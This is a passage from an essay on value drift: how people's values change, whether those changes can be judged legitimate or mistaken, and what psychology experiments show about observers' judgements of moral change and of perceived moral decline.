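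In a comment on the post, Hanson largely agreed. He wrote that we value things about our culture that would be lost if a very different one replaced it, and that Romans who liked their culture should have wanted to prevent its fall. He had encouraged people to look at their culture from outside so that they would see the threat to it. That is a reasonable use of the theory, but selection then explains only why the culture may disappear, and its members' reason to mind comes from their own values.

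Whether a norm is adaptive is a factual question, at least once someone specifies whose survival counts and over what period. A demographer could measure how fast two communities grow without preferring either. But one of Hanson's readers pointed out that many other measures, such as the height of a culture's tallest buildings, are just as objective. A man who doesn't want children has no obvious reason to be troubled that he is failing by the standard of reproduction. Hanson replied that adaptiveness determined which cultures have ever existed. The reader answered that this doesn't explain why anyone should care about adaptiveness.

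Hanson's better argument is that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs those descendants to exist. This makes survival a means to other ends, so it should persuade many people who don't value survival for its own sake. But the argument only works if what they care about survives too. A choir that becomes a football club to attract members may last another century, but that doesn't help anyone who wanted the singing to continue.

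Hanson's interviewer found the argument suspiciously circular. In this argument, our culture is dying because it is maladapted, and we want to save its most precious parts from natural selection, but our resistance to selection is killing it. The circularity disappears if survival is only a means. People who prize open inquiry, for instance, then have to decide which other norms they would give up so that a culture with open inquiry can last, and knowing which norms are adaptive isn't enough to make that decision.

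People also easily confuse being maladaptive, or harmful to a society's survival, with being morally wrong. A reader of Hanson's essay on abstraction asked whether drift might be good, since most people in 1500 would have been horrified by women voting and would have seen such changes as "horrifically maladaptive". They might well have thought the changes wicked, but their horror is poor evidence that the changes would make a society less likely to survive.

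Hanson himself gives a reason not to treat our wish to survive as an impartial standard. Much like Street, he argues on Minds Almost Meeting, his podcast with Callard, that we should expect evolution to have shaped people's idea of the good as well as their desires. If so, people who judge cultures by their chances of survival are still using a value that selection helped give them.

### Legitimate and illegitimate change

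In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann proposes a different way to judge a change by its cause. Ammann argues that because people's values are malleable, we need to distinguish legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. The word "legitimate" comes from political philosophy, where it often concerns procedure. A government that won a fair election is legitimate even if it governs badly. Similarly, Ammann wants to assess how a person came to have a value without first deciding whether the value is good.

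In Ammann's examples, three people come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep from boredom at a concert but suspects that he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, until he loves the music as much as a friend of his does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates the love of jazz and uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques to instil it. Finley has no particular opinion about jazz until a recommendation algorithm supplies a stream of videos about it, and becomes obsessed within weeks.

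All three end up with the same love of jazz, so any difference in legitimacy must come from how they acquired it. Ammann suggests two criteria, which are how far the person determined the process and whether they could still slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel's change meets both criteria and Elsa's largely fails them. Finley's is in between. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but the company designed the algorithm mainly to make money, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use. Ammann also argues that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes.

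One reader objected that a change might be acceptable even if the person couldn't stop it halfway, as when someone has to cross a hanging bridge where stopping is dangerous. Ammann saw the appeal of this but was willing to miss out on some good changes. Ammann's standard would usually forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, because the people affected couldn't back out. That may be a sensible rule, since people who are sure they know what others should value have often been wrong. But it gives self-determination priority over peace, and someone with other values could reasonably reject it. Ammann's approach therefore avoids evaluating the new value but still depends on evaluating the process that led to it.

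Another reader raised the problem that powerful people have caused many past changes in values for their own purposes. Leaders stir up aggressive nationalism, for example, and employers may be partly responsible for how much people value a successful career. Ammann agreed, and added that we can't decide what counts as legitimate from outside this history, because it has shaped both what we value and what we can know. We can only look for methods that sometimes help us see past the ideas we grew up with, and Ammann doubts that any method does so reliably.

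This difficulty extends to Ammann's criteria. Someone from a culture that prizes individual choice will probably find self-determination an obvious test. Someone who grew up believing that the young should learn what to love from their elders might be more suspicious of Daniel, who changed himself, than of a boy whose grandfather made him practise the trumpet every day. Each would probably be just as sure of the other's view if they had been raised the way the other was, so their confidence is weak evidence that either is right.

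### Four ways to reach the same weights

In each of four imagined versions of Marta's life, the weight she gives to strangers falls from 0.7 to 0.3, and a researcher has a complete record of the causes.

In the first version, a fall damages Marta's brain, and within weeks she no longer wants to work abroad. Brain scans and the timing could make the cause clear. One of Ammann's readers suggested that a change is illegitimate if something rearranges the inside of a person's skull. But antidepressants do this too, and many people are glad of the effects. The reader then wondered whether taking a drug voluntarily makes the difference, but a patient can agree to take a drug and then suffer an effect that nobody predicted. Even a foreseen effect can be troubling. The reader imagined a pill that comes with a million dollars and makes whoever takes it one per cent more like a mass murderer. Each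 pill makes the next easier to accept, so someone could become very like a mass murderer through a series of informed choices.

Knowing the cause also doesn't tell us which values should count afterwards. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, discusses Mr Amato, who has Alzheimer's disease and lives in a care facility. Dementia can cause people to lose their grip on things that used to matter to them. Those who decide for them must then choose whether to consider their former values or go by how they see things now. Two relatives could accept the same diagnosis and still disagree about this. An injury could even be welcome if it made a cruel man gentle.

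In the second version, Marta spends years in aid posts, where hunger upsets her a little less each year, and eventually the job near home seems more attractive. Nobody intended this change, and she never decided on it. This version is the closest of the four to the everyday meaning of drift. It is less clear whether she could have changed course. She had ways to do so, such as taking a long break or talking to a colleague, but she could have used them only if she had noticed what was happening.

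Repetition made Marta less responsive to hunger, but it made Daniel more responsive to jazz. Daniel was also aspiring, in Callard's sense, to a value he couldn't yet fully appreciate. A researcher could establish that Daniel was trying to appreciate something and that Marta wasn't trying to become indifferent, but this wouldn't show whether jazz deserved the effort. After all, a recruit may also work hard to develop the taste for cruelty he admires in older soldiers.

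In the third version, Marta's sister wants her to come home and keeps sending her photographs of the unhappy children of aid workers. The photographs are genuine, but the sister has picked the most distressing ones. If drift is undirected change, the resulting change in Marta isn't drift, because her sister is steering it. Yet many people would object to it more than to the change in the second version, in which nobody did anything wrong. The idea that drift is change with a certain kind of cause therefore covers two proposals. One counts changes that nobody is steering, which includes Marta's growing used to hunger but not the effect of her sister's campaign. The other counts illegitimate changes, which would include the effect of the campaign if the sister's methods were unfair, and exclude Marta's growing used to hunger if she was free to change course while abroad.

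It is also hard to say what makes the sister's methods unfair. A charity that wants Marta to go abroad may choose distressing photographs too, and her old friends might call that raising awareness. The researcher can find out who chose the pictures and why, what they left out, and whether Marta would have reacted differently if she had known this. But even a fair account leaves things out, and whether the missing pictures mattered depends partly on how much weight the children's unhappiness deserves.

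In the last version, a friend argues that parents take on a duty to their children that they don't have to strangers. Marta thinks about it for several weeks and comes to agree. The researcher could in principle find out whether she was following the argument or just trusted her friend. If she would have been equally convinced by the same argument with an obvious gap in it, the reasoning probably had little to do with her change of mind. If she would have noticed the gap and objected, she was at least paying attention to the reasoning. These are facts about Marta, and the researcher can establish them without taking a view on what parents owe their children.

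But a person can reason carefully from a bad premise. Many people who grew up among slaveholders learned elaborate defences of slavery, and some of them would have noticed a missing step in an argument. To say that Marta responded to a good reason, the researcher has to judge whether parents have this special duty and whether it outweighs the help she could give abroad. A second researcher with the same record might think she had talked herself into staying at home, and the two could not settle their disagreement by learning more about what caused her to change her mind.

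## Whether people can judge changes in their own values

If Marta tries to settle the two researchers' disagreement herself by asking at 40 whether parents really owe their children so much, she will answer using the values she has held since her friend's argument changed her mind. At 20 she would have used different ones. Some people conclude that nobody can judge a change in their own values fairly. They say that any set of values is the best one by its own standard, so the old self must call every change bad and the new self must call it good.

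### Where self-endorsement holds

Marta's scores have already shown why something close to this holds for an agent that always picks the option with the highest score and cares about nothing else. The general theorem is that if the agent's scoring rule *U* picks option *a*, and a different rule *V* would pick *b* from the same options, then

*U*(*a*) ≥ *U*(*b*).

An agent with rule *U* therefore gains nothing, as judged by *U*, from switching to *V*. By the same reasoning, *V*(*b*) ≥ *V*(*a*), so an agent that has switched has no reason to switch back.

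The theorem is weaker than the slogan because the two scores can be equal. If Marta's weight on strangers fell from 0.7 to 0.5, she would still take the post abroad, so by her old weights the change would be neither a loss nor an improvement.

The theorem also assumes that an agent's values make a difference only through the option it picks. Suppose an aid organisation notices that its most single-minded staff burn out, so it reserves its best post for people whose weight on strangers is 0.6 or less. The post would do 12 units of good for strangers and 4 for Marta's family. By her weights at 20, it scores 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 4 = 9.6, while option A scores 7.6, but her weight of 0.7 on strangers disqualifies her. If she could lower that weight to 0.6, she would qualify for the post and take it, and the outcome would score 2.0 higher than option A by her original weights.

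Callard calls this kind of change *self-cultivation*, in which people alter themselves to serve something they already value. For example, she gave up vegetarianism for her Hungarian hosts and tried to enjoy the meat as well as eat it, because she thought a good guest takes pleasure in what the hosts offer. The change served values she already held, so she had no reason to regret it beforehand.

### Wants that people would rather not have

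People can also want to have different wants. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt contrasted two drug addicts. Both crave the drug, but one approves of the craving and the other wishes it would go away. If the unwilling addict's craving disappeared overnight, the addict would see this as an improvement both before and after it happened. Leela, who eats meat but would be glad to become a vegan, is in a similar position.

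A defender of the slogan could answer that, on Scheffler's account, the craving was never one of the unwilling addict's values, because the addict doesn't think it is warranted. The addict would then be using their values to reject a mere desire, and self-endorsement would still hold for values.

That is a fair answer, but it doesn't cover people whose values conflict. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of her book *Aspiration*, Callard (2018) considers a person with exactly three values. If this person asks whether the first is worth having, her answer is biased because she already holds it. She could ask instead whether someone with only the other two should adopt the first, but the answer would be about someone else.

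A person can notice that one of her values fits badly with the rest. In one of Callard's examples, a woman's concern for her appearance gets in the way of a deeper commitment to equality. She may conclude that she ought to care less about her appearance, yet still care just as much. Reaching this conclusion does not yet change what she values, as Callard points out, so she is judging against a value she still holds.

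In other cases of conflict, the old self can't clearly judge the change. Suppose that at 20 Marta had never settled how much strangers mattered compared with her family, and any weight between 0.4 and 0.8 seemed reasonable to her. At 0.8, the post abroad scores 8.4 and the job near home scores 4.0. At 0.4, the post abroad scores 5.2 and the job near home scores 6.0. If she later settled on 0.4 and took the job near home, her younger self would have no clear ground for calling this a loss.

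### Questioning values a few at a time

In Minds Almost Meeting's *Can We Change Values?*, Hanson and Callard argue about how far such self-criticism can go. Hanson observes that people fill their heads quickly and carelessly with whatever they pick up from parents or films, so they should expect to find things there that they would rather replace. He sees no reason to exempt values. Nobody can question all their values at once, but the same is true of beliefs. Someone who doubts a newspaper story, for example, relies on other beliefs about newspapers.

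He suggests several methods. People can compare their choices in similar cases and look for inconsistencies. They can work out previously unconsidered consequences of a value, and may recoil from them. They can also spend time with people who value different things.

Callard replies that anyone who criticises their own values for inconsistency is holding the value of consistency fixed. She loves buying dresses and also wants space in her bedroom. Seeing that these conflict doesn't tell her which to give up. To decide, she has to know which matters more to her, and that is the value she isn't questioning. She thinks beliefs are different, because people can test them for truth. Descartes tried to doubt everything until he reached something he couldn't doubt, and she knows of nobody who has proposed doing the same for desires.

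She therefore calls the changes that consistency can produce "pretty shallow". People eventually run into something they care about more deeply and dislike the thought of changing. In her view, people's values change on a larger scale when they come to appreciate more fully something they already care about a little, and other things then matter less to them.

Hanson offered his own life as evidence. He used to pursue the usual markers of status, but came to care more about other kinds of success, partly because he met high-status people and saw how little they got out of their status. Callard thought instead that he still cared about status, but only as a reward for things that were really good, and that the important change was his discovery of how much insights mattered. Similarly, she used to collect books, but by the end of college she was throwing them out once she had read them. She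 said she could explain how she stopped valuing books only by explaining how she realised she valued the ideas in them.

Hanson thought people could describe the same re-weighting as either adding or subtracting. This is true of Marta's weights, which always add up to 1, so one can't fall without the other rising. But we can distinguish the two descriptions by comparing both values with a third good, such as free time. Suppose that at 20 she would give up seven hours of free time for one more unit of help to strangers, and three hours for one more unit of good to her family. Here are two ways she might have reached her weights at 40.

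| | Hours for a unit of help to strangers | Hours for a unit of good to family | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 20 | 7 | 3 | 0.7 and 0.3 |
| At 40, if family came to matter more | 7 | 16.3 | 0.3 and 0.7 |
| At 40, if strangers came to matter less | 1.3 | 3 | 0.3 and 0.7 |

Many parents would recognise themselves in the middle row, and someone worn down by years of aid work might recognise themselves in the last. The comparison assumes that an hour of free time matters as much to Marta at 40 as it did at 20. Anyone who makes this comparison is therefore holding one value fixed to examine others, as Hanson recommends.

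Another of Hanson's examples is harder for Callard to explain. He had long cared about libertarian policies and had assumed that cultures with such policies were more likely to survive. Then he noticed that the successful cultures of the past hadn't been very libertarian. Forced to choose, he put survival first and became much less libertarian. Callard could say that he had valued survival more deeply all along. But Hanson said he had never needed to rank the two while they seemed compatible, and without a ranking it is hard to see what would make one deeper.

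Callard's case is stronger when two people share too little for an argument from consistency to work. Hanson mentioned older Americans who love the country they grew up in and are dismayed that the young don't mind losing it. If the young aren't contradicting themselves, their elders can't point to an inconsistency, but the young might still learn to see what their elders see in that country.

### Rebuilding the boat

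Philosophers often describe self-criticism with an image from the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath, in which sailors have to repair their boat at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others. Callard agrees that nobody can step off the boat, but she warns against confusing it with the ship of Theseus, whose owners kept it the same by replacing each rotten plank with a similar one. Neurath's crew could gradually turn a rowing boat into a warship, or even an aeroplane.

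This weakens Callard's own objection to Hanson. A woman might hold her love of her family fixed while she revises her ambitions, and years later hold the new ambitions fixed while she revises what she wants from her family. Each revision leaves some values untouched, but no value has to survive all of them. Callard's objection still has some force, because someone who only wants her values to fit together has no reason to adopt a radically different set.

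She finds that reason in aspiration, as when she worked at coming to care about the classics. Her account answers a dilemma she adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from the values a person already has, the person hasn't really changed. If it doesn't, it came from luck or outside influence, so the change wasn't the person's own work.

Callard's solution is that people can partly grasp a value. Hartman's *Book Review* of *Aspiration* illustrates this with Gina, a student who doesn't much enjoy classical music but has glimpsed something in it, and who signs up for a music appreciation course. If she followed decision theory and chose whatever best satisfied her present preferences, she would take a psychology course instead. Callard thinks Gina has what *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) calls a proleptic reason, which she can partly see now but will fully understand only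 if she succeeds in learning to appreciate the music.

Gina is another exception to self-endorsement, because she thinks her present response to music is inadequate, though she can't say exactly what is missing. On Callard's account, an aspirant like Gina looks up to the person she is trying to become and measures her present self against that person. Someone who resolves to become a better person usually expects the reverse, that the later self will be judged by the earlier self's standards.

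But this doesn't tell us when to trust the later self. Gina may end up saying that this was what she had been after all along, and Elsa, who learned to love jazz in a cult, may say the same. Callard's theory can't use their satisfaction to tell them apart, and it assumes that what an aspirant learns to value is worth valuing. Callard acknowledges elsewhere that people's values can degenerate, but sets those cases aside. According to Hartman, she holds that nobody can aspire to be a gangster. On that view, a boy who studies older gangsters and practises being ruthless isn't aspiring, even if his efforts feel to him just as Gina's feel to her.

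Gina's approval is some evidence, because she might have been disappointed. If she had finished the course and still found the music dull, she would have learned that her glimpses had misled her. Someone who takes a pill that guarantees a love of music can't be disappointed in this way, so their later pleasure shows only that the pill works.

### Choosing a life one cannot yet judge

The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks people cannot prepare for some changes in this way. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines that people can become vampires. Everyone who has become one says it is wonderful and that no human could understand what it is like. Someone who is still human has no good way to decide whether to join them.

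Paul's main real-life example is having a first child, which can teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way and change what they care about. A childless person comparing the two lives doesn't know how much to value being a parent. Asking parents helps only so much, because they judge parenthood using preferences that it may have given them. Paul suggests that people should base the choice partly on whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become.

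Hanson's experience supports the first half of this. He said on the podcast that parents find out how much they love their children mainly by being with them, in ways they couldn't have anticipated.

Callard replies that people rarely make such a change in one decision. *Aspiration*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, and *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"* (Thomason, 2019) both discuss this disagreement. On Callard's view, would-be parents learn gradually what it is to care for a child. Marta, for example, might have spent several summers looking after a nephew before she decided to have children. Callard also defends grief over infertility as rational, while Hartman says Paul considers it irrational. If people could begin to value parenthood only once they had a child, it would be hard to understand what an infertile couple was grieving for.

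This answers the problem of ignorance well, but it doesn't solve the problem of verdicts, because people also change gradually as they learn. By her third summer with her nephew, Marta may judge family life by somewhat different standards than she did at the start. She could be content with every stage and still wonder whether the whole thing had been a mistake.

### Being wrong at the foundation

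Andy Egan argued that quasi-realists can't make sense of this last worry. According to *quasi-realism*, a theory developed mainly by the British philosopher Simon Blackburn, someone who says that slavery is wrong is expressing an attitude such as disapproval rather than describing a moral fact. Quasi-realists still want to explain why people can talk about moral truth and mistakes in the usual way.

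Blackburn therefore had to explain what people mean when they say they might be wrong. He admires information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence, and knows that people who lack them form bad opinions. He thinks it would be "unpardonably smug" to consider himself exempt. On his account, when he suspects that one of his moral opinions is mistaken, he suspects that he would give it up if he improved in these respects.

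Egan (2007), in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, replied that this works for shallow mistakes but not for fundamental ones. He called a belief *stable* if the believer would keep it through every change that the believer would endorse as an improvement. Suppose that Marta at 40 has a stable belief that parents should put their children first, and her oldest friend has a stable belief that they shouldn't. If Marta is a quasi-realist, the argument runs as follows:

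1. Marta can say that her friend is mistaken, even though nothing the friend would accept as an improvement would help. The friend started from the wrong place.
2. When Marta says that she herself might be mistaken, she means that some improvement might change her mind.
3. If her belief is stable, no improvement would change her mind.
4. So she can't suppose that her own belief is both stable and mistaken.

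Marta seems to have a guarantee against a kind of error that other people can make. If her friend is also a quasi-realist, the friend can claim the same guarantee.

Blackburn answered that Egan had confused changes that are improvements with changes that the believer would regard as improvements. Marta's belief is stable if it survives every change she would regard as an improvement. But there may be real improvements she wouldn't recognise, and one of them might change her mind. Step 3 therefore doesn't follow from the definition.

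Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, thinks this is correct as far as it goes, but that Blackburn still needs to explain exactly what people are thinking when they think they might be wrong. Two other replies directly address the charge of smugness. Lenman's *Gibbardian Humility* (2014) examines what the vice of smugness is. Gamester (2022), in *Fallibility without Facts*, argues that when two reasonable outlooks disagree fundamentally, it may be indeterminate which is correct. In that case, Marta would have no protection that her friend lacked.

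The dispute is about what quasi-realists can consistently say. A realist such as Nagel can easily say that he might be fundamentally wrong, but this doesn't help him find out whether he is. Marta can have evidence that she is fallible without settling which theory is right. Hanson suggested that people look at their own record, because someone who has often changed a great deal after thinking things over should expect to do so again. Marta has already reversed her priorities once, so she has some reason to distrust her present confidence. She can do so without being able to say which of her values is mistaken, just as an author can stand by every sentence in a long book and still expect an error somewhere.

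### Gandhi and the pills

Even a person who takes this advice can go wrong by small steps. In Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses, because he doesn't want people to die. The person then offers him the same amount to take a milder pill, like the one Ammann's reader imagined, which would reduce his reluctance to murder by only 1 per cent. With 99 per cent of his old reluctance, he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone, and the money could save lives, so he accepts.

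After that, he can have another $1 million for each pill. Suppose the original Gandhi would take five and stop at 95 per cent. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth will care a little less about pacifism, and may regard 90 per cent as safe.

Alexander supposes that every Gandhi is comfortable with a Gandhi up to 5 per cent more murderous than himself. The original Gandhi's limit is 95 per cent, but it falls to 94 after one pill and 93 after two. Because the limit is always five pills away, he never hesitates to take the next one, and after a hundred pills he has $100 million and no objection to murder.

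In his work on Egan, Ridge distinguishes three standards for judging a series of changes, which are useful for describing what goes wrong: the person's current standards, their standards at each stage, and their standards at the end. Ridge had improvements in mind, but the distinction also applies to bargains. Only the first five pills are acceptable by Gandhi's original standards, but all of them are acceptable by the standards he has at each stage. Marta's gradual move towards her family was similar, since she gave up far less by her latest weights than by those she had at 20.

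But weaker objections don't always lead to disaster. Suppose Gandhi has no fixed comfort zone and simply weighs the money against the harm. The original Gandhi would need $100,000 to accept the extra risk from the first pill, $300,000 for the second, $500,000 for the third, and so on, up to $900,000 for the fifth and $1.1 million for the sixth. At $1 million a pill, he would stop after five. By then he minds each harm 5 per cent less, so his price for the sixth pill has fallen to 0.95 × $1.1 million, or $1,045,000, and he still turns it down.

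The result is different if each pill does the same harm as before but removes a tenth of his original objection. After five pills, his price for the sixth is only $550,000, and he continues through the tenth, which removes the last of his objection. By the original Gandhi's reckoning, the first five pills bring in $5 million and do $2.5 million worth of harm. The last five bring in another $5 million but do $7.5 million worth of harm, which cancels his earlier net gain. So whether he slides depends on how quickly his objection weakens compared with how quickly the danger grows.

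### What a letter or an oath can do

Suppose Marta at 20 writes a letter to herself at 40, recording that she prefers the job abroad to the one near home and how much of her family's well-being she would give up to help strangers. After reading it at 40, she can no longer tell herself that she always put her family first, but the letter can't make her care. She may think a sweet and rather naive girl wrote it, much as Alexander's 95 per cent Gandhi considers the original a "stuck-up goody-goody".

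The letter would be more useful if she also wrote down which kinds of change she would accept. She might accept changing her mind because aid turned out not to work, but not because she had grown used to comfort. At 40 she can check which of these happened. If it was comfort, she may still be troubled by it, because people often go on disapproving of certain ways of changing after they have changed. However, at 20 she can list only the reasons she can imagine. If Paul is right, some of what she will learn as a parent couldn't have been on the list.

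Gandhi needs something stronger than a letter, because he wants to control what his later self does. Alexander suggests that he swear an oath to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Either would set up what Alexander calls a *Schelling fence*, an arbitrary line that matters because Gandhi has committed himself to defending it. The arrangement with the friend works because the pills don't change his attachment to his possessions. It can keep him at 95 per cent, though by then he would disagree with the limit and like to move it to 90.

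An oath gives the earlier self power over the later one, but the earlier self may not deserve that power. Callard discusses the philosopher Richard Holton's account of why a smoker should keep a resolution to quit. The smoker made it calmly, expecting temptation to distort his judgement later, so his earlier self was better placed to decide. Callard argues that when the later self has acquired a new value, the earlier self has no such advantage and merely came first.

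Gandhi is more like the smoker. He took the pills for money, and they taught him nothing about violence, so he has good reason to defer to the man he was before. But suppose a planter's son swears at 20 that he will never free his family's slaves, and has a friend hold his fortune as security. By 40 he has talked with the people he owns and is ashamed of owning them. His oath works the same way as Gandhi's, but it now keeps him from acting on the most important thing he has learned. To decide whether to keep his oath, each man has to judge what has happened to him since he swore it, using the values he has now.

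These difficulties limit how well people can detect changes in their own values and how far they can trust their judgements of those changes. Without a record, Gandhi might not notice how far he had come, since no single pill made much difference. Even with one, he might judge poorly whether the pills had harmed him, but he could make that mistake only because they had changed him. After ninety-five pills, he would accept $1 million to take the murder pill he once refused, because it would take him only 5 per cent further. Even if he thought this decision wiser, he could hardly deny that he had once decided differently.

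## Experiments on how observers and their scales affect judgements of change

Gandhi's friends may be no better placed than he is to judge how he has changed, even though they have taken no pills. They have values of their own, their memories are selective, and where they draw the line between violent and harmless acts can change. Psychologists have tested how each of these affects people's judgements of change.

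### Whether a changed person is still the same underneath

Suppose two of Marta's cousins hear that she has turned down the post abroad. One says she has finally become who she really is, and the other says she has lost herself. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested whether such remarks depend on what the speaker approves of. They asked about the *true self*, which people think of as the deepest, most authentic part of a person, as opposed to a more superficial "surface self".

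In the first study, about 130 people read short descriptions of someone whose behaviour had changed for the better or for the worse. They were more likely to say that the person's true self had emerged if the change was for the better. In the second study, about 200 people who called themselves liberal or conservative judged changes towards liberal or conservative values. Each group was more likely than the other to see the true self in a change towards its own values.

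Lee and Feldman, in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 Americans, after reviewers had approved their plan. Both results held up, but their sizes changed. Partial eta squared, which measures how much of the variation in people's answers a factor accounts for, leaving aside the other factors in the analysis, fell from 0.39 to 0.20 for the first study and rose from 0.04 to 0.35 for the second. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because the original figure for the second study was imprecise, and Lee and Feldman used a different rating scale and let people describe themselves as politically independent.

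An observer's values may influence whether they think a person's deeper values have changed, as well as whether they see a gain or a loss. A cousin who admires devotion to family may believe that Marta had put her family first all along, and one who admires aid workers may believe that she still puts strangers first but has given in to her relatives. Neither would then say that her deeper values had changed. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, note that earlier research found that moral judgements affect beliefs about what a person values, whether the person is happy and whether they have shown weakness of will. They trace these effects to people's beliefs about the true self.

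Tobia (2015) went further and asked whether someone who changes is still the same person at all. The experiment used a story based on Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century American railway worker who survived an explosion that drove an iron rod through his head. In the version quoted in Knobe's *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts*, Phineas is extremely kind and enjoys helping people until the accident makes him remarkably different. Other participants read about the opposite change, from cruelty to kindness.

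Participants then read about two characters, Art and Bart. Art thinks Phineas has changed in some respects but is still the same person, while Bart thinks the man after the accident is someone else. Participants marked their own view on a scale from 1 (strong agreement with Art) to 7 (strong agreement with Bart). Those who read about a change for the worse leaned further towards Bart than the other group did. If identity depended only on how much someone had changed, both groups should have given similar answers.

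The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who intends to give his land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he arranges for his wife to hold him to the plan. Years later he asks her to release him, and she may feel that agreeing would betray the young man she married. LSE's *Gauging Personal Identity* suggests that readers may share this feeling partly because they see the change as being for the worse, as well as large. If he had started out greedy and later wanted to help the peasants, he might not have seemed to betray anyone.

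Tobia's participants may have been responding to the loss of a purpose in life, and not only to the loss of goodness, because a kind man who becomes cruel loses both. Taylor, Kalbach and Rose tried to separate the two losses in three studies, one of which was about Stanley, a hacker of bad character who is injured in an accident. They varied whether he kept his purpose and whether he kept his moral character, and concluded that only the loss of purpose directly affected people's judgements of identity.

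*One—But Not the Same* examines the other doubt, which is about the words "same person". People say that a friend hasn't been the same person since her divorce without meaning that she has literally become someone else. Tobia used Art and Bart to steer participants away from this loose sense, but some may have had it in mind anyway. If so, their answers were about how much Phineas had changed, which makes the result even more relevant to drift, because they treated a change from kindness to cruelty as greater than an equal change in the other direction.

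### The belief that people are getting worse

People judging changes in a whole society agree far more than Marta's cousins do. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 survey questions that had asked 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019 whether other people's morality had changed. On 84 per cent of the questions, most people said it had declined, and this belief was no more common at the end of the period than at the start. In 59 other countries, most people reported a decline on 86 per cent of 58 similar questions.

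To measure how large a decline people perceived, Mastroianni and Gilbert asked Americans to rate from 1 to 7 how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were in different years. In one survey, 698 people gave average ratings of 4.91 for 2000, 4.76 for 2010 and 4.39 for 2020. In another, 347 people gave average ratings of 5.20 for the year they were born, 4.89 for the year they turned 20 and 4.28 for 2020. Older people reported a larger total decline than younger people, but only because their ratings covered more years; the decline they reported per year was about the same.

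If these beliefs were right, people's descriptions of their own time should have become gloomier over the decades. Mastroianni and Gilbert found 107 questions about the present that surveys had repeated at least ten years apart, with answers from about 4.5 million Americans between 1965 and 2020. Respondents reported, for example, whether people had treated them with respect the day before and how often they had carried a stranger's belongings in the past year. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 per cent of the variation in answers. The result was similar for 7.4 million people in other countries.

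Mastroianni and Gilbert recognise that a vague word could hide a real decline. People in Los Angeles might have called the traffic heavy in both 1942 and 2022, but it would be a mistake to infer that traffic had not increased. They answer that most of their questions were about specific behaviour, such as letting a stranger go ahead in a queue. The meaning of "stranger" is unlikely to have changed in just the way needed to conceal a loss of kindness.

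They explain the belief in decline by two biases. People notice bad news about others more than good news, and the media supply plenty of it, so the present looks bad. Bad memories also fade, or lose their emotional force, faster than good ones, so the past looks better than it was. If they are right, people should see less decline among those they know well, about whom they have more good news, and in the years before they were born, which they can't remember.

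Both predictions held. The 283 participants in one survey thought that people in general had become worse by 0.15 points between 2005 and 2020, but that the people they knew had improved by 0.23 points. Another 387 people rated five periods.

| Period | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 40 years before the participant's birth | 5.05 |
| 20 years before | 5.14 |
| Year of birth | 5.13 |
| Year the participant turned 20 | 4.96 |
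| 2021 | 4.27 |

On average, then, people thought the decline had begun at about the time they were born. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that repeats published experiments, ran this last survey again with 533 people, and its *Report #10* (2024) confirms all four of the study's main findings. But the survey measures what people believe about the past, so repeating it cannot show that those beliefs are wrong.

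Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?* doubts that the perceived decline is an illusion. One objection is that most of the survey questions about the present cover only 2000 to 2015, which may be too short for a gradual decline to show. One of the few long series tracks the share of people who say that others can be trusted, which fell from about 45 to 30 per cent over some fifty years. Mastroianni and Gilbert's method classes this change as negligible. Alexander thought this must be wrong, but was unsure how the statistics had produced it.

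The year explains little of the variation in answers because people disagree a great deal within any given year. If 37.5 per cent say yes overall, the variance of the answers is 0.375 × 0.625, or 0.234. If the yearly share falls steadily by 0.15, the variance due to the year is only 0.15²/12, or 0.0019. The year therefore explains about 0.8 per cent of the variation, the figure the post quotes, even though the share of people who trust others has fallen by a third. On a question that divides people evenly, 0.3 per cent would correspond to a steady shift of about 9 percentage points. The surveys are therefore much stronger evidence against a collapse in everyday decency than against a slow decline.

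The post's second complaint, made with more confidence, is about standards. Someone born in 1940 may have learned that morality meant going to church, staying chaste until marriage and avoiding drugs. Between 1940 and 2020, church membership in the United States fell from about 75 to 50 per cent, and the share of people who had sex before marriage rose from about 20 to 75 per cent. A person who sees a decline by the standards of 1940 hasn't misremembered the past or misread the news. Perhaps each generation correctly sees its society moving away from the morality it grew up with.

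This explanation can't easily account for all the results in the table above. Values change before a person's birth as well as after it, so the more distant past should also look bad by the standards of the birth year. The average rating is 0.86 points lower for 2021 than for the birth year, but only 0.08 points lower for 40 years before birth. The post treats this small dip as evidence for the explanation. Participants may have known too little about life before they were born to notice what they would have disliked. They may also have thought well of their acquaintances because people tend to spend time with those who share their standards. The surveys don't show how much of the perceived decline comes from faulty memory and how much from people keeping a standard that others dropped.

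When Mastroianni and Gilbert collected beliefs about moral decline, they left out topics whose moral importance had changed considerably, such as men holding doors open for women, and topics on which Americans disagreed, such as going to church. This was a sensible way to compare like with like, but it limited their studies to whether people live up to standards that have remained widely shared. The studies were not designed to examine value drift, which concerns standards that have not remained widely shared.

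### Categories that widen as clear cases become rare

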